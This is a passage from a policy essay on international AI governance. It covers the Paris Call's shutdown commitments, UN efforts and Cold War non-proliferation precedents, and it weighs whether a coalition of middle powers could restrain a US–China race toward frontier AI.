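The September appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is the most ambitious. Its signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain thresholds of ability. The Netherlands and the UAE signed it, but it does not mention chips, machines or data centres, which those two countries could withhold.

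French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, an agreement on AI safety signed by AI companies. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to have ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Their promise of outside testing is weaker because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak. Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

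More governments signed the Paris Call later. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Macron says 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. He also argues that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in signatories' markets. That would add a penalty for refusing, which the Paris Call now lacks, but governments would have to be willing to lose access to popular products.

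Guterres brings legitimacy more than power. He said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion of AI. But the United States and China can each veto binding action by the Security Council. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres warned in September that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem.

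At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that small states should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. She wants the switch to be a condition of sale. It would protect a Barbadian bank from a faulty model the bank had bought, but not from an AI agent attacking the bank from a server abroad.

A government gives up little by signing a declaration, so signing is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice. The appeals could still help with practical work. Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents without defining the term. At a Security Council meeting in September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Other countries could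 draft both without waiting for the two leaders.

### What smaller powers achieved in the Cold War

In September 1961, 25 countries that didn't want to join either superpower's camp met in Belgrade and founded the Non-Aligned Movement. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on the day the conference opened. The countries at the conference urged Kennedy and Khrushchev to negotiate.

Non-aligned countries did better when they bargained for themselves. Egypt, for instance, got Soviet money for the Aswan High Dam after the United States withdrew its offer. The Gulf states are bargaining similarly for chips. Cold War bargaining brought some countries dams and steel mills, but it did not slow the arms race. Al Majalla points out that smaller powers did not end the superpowers' dominance by building their own nuclear weapons either, which suggests that national AI projects may not change much.

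The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a greater success. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began campaigning for it at the UN in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously backed an Irish resolution. Eight non-aligned countries at the disarmament talks in Geneva, including India, Mexico and Sweden, then insisted that the nuclear powers accept obligations too. After the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, Mexico and others won stronger wording on access to civilian nuclear energy and a new article that commits all members to negotiate in good faith to end the arms race.

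The treaty helped limit the number of nuclear powers. Kennedy had feared there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s, and there are nine today. But the superpowers largely ignored the new article for years, and the world's stockpile grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty unfair.

Smaller countries succeeded partly because both superpowers also wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Several of these smaller countries could have built nuclear weapons, and Sweden had done serious research on them, so promising not to build them gave these countries bargaining power. Few middle powers could credibly threaten to build frontier AI, so the same promise would give them less bargaining power. An AI treaty on the same pattern might keep out new competitors while American and Chinese developers kept racing.

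Sweden's later work on verification is a more encouraging precedent. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists began designing a network to detect underground nuclear tests. When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, much of the technical work was ready. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already tests both American and Chinese models, could do similar groundwork for AI.

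### Could a coalition restrain both leaders?

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together and said that on AI they should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, had proposed a much more forceful coalition, whose members would agree not to build superintelligence and would put economic pressure on countries that tried. As more countries joined, the coalition would become strong enough to press Washington and Beijing to accept limits. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, founded ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

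RAND's two-country game shows how much pressure the coalition would need. When haste does little harm (a *c* of 1), racing alone raises a country's payoff from 6 to 7.4. A penalty of more than 1.4 on any country that raced would make mutual restraint stable. With a penalty of more than 2.4, each country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

These penalties are small compared with the advantage of reaching AGI first, which is 8 in the example. If that advantage were ten times as large, the coalition would need a penalty of more than 23 even to make mutual restraint stable. Economic pressure could therefore work on governments that expect limited gains from AGI, but it would probably fail with a government that expected lasting dominance.

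Middle powers lack the compute to win the race, which is the usual objection to a coalition, but together they could still penalize the countries that are racing. ASML, for example, has more influence over who can make advanced chips than any European AI developer.

Enforcement is a harder problem. To restrain both leaders, the coalition would have to punish the United States as well as China, but many of its likely members rely on American troops, chips and cloud services. Washington could offer one member more chips to leave, or threaten another with tariffs. If the coalition punished only China, the United States would keep racing, and Beijing would have good reason to see the coalition as part of the American camp. Time is also short. Even if governments met Guterres's deadline, they would finish the framework in late 2027, which may be too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

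Middle powers could do more if both leading countries wanted restraint but did not trust each other. The United States and China are each unlikely to let the other's officials inspect their most advanced data centres. Each might accept inspectors from a country such as Singapore or Switzerland if it were confident that they would not pass on what they saw.
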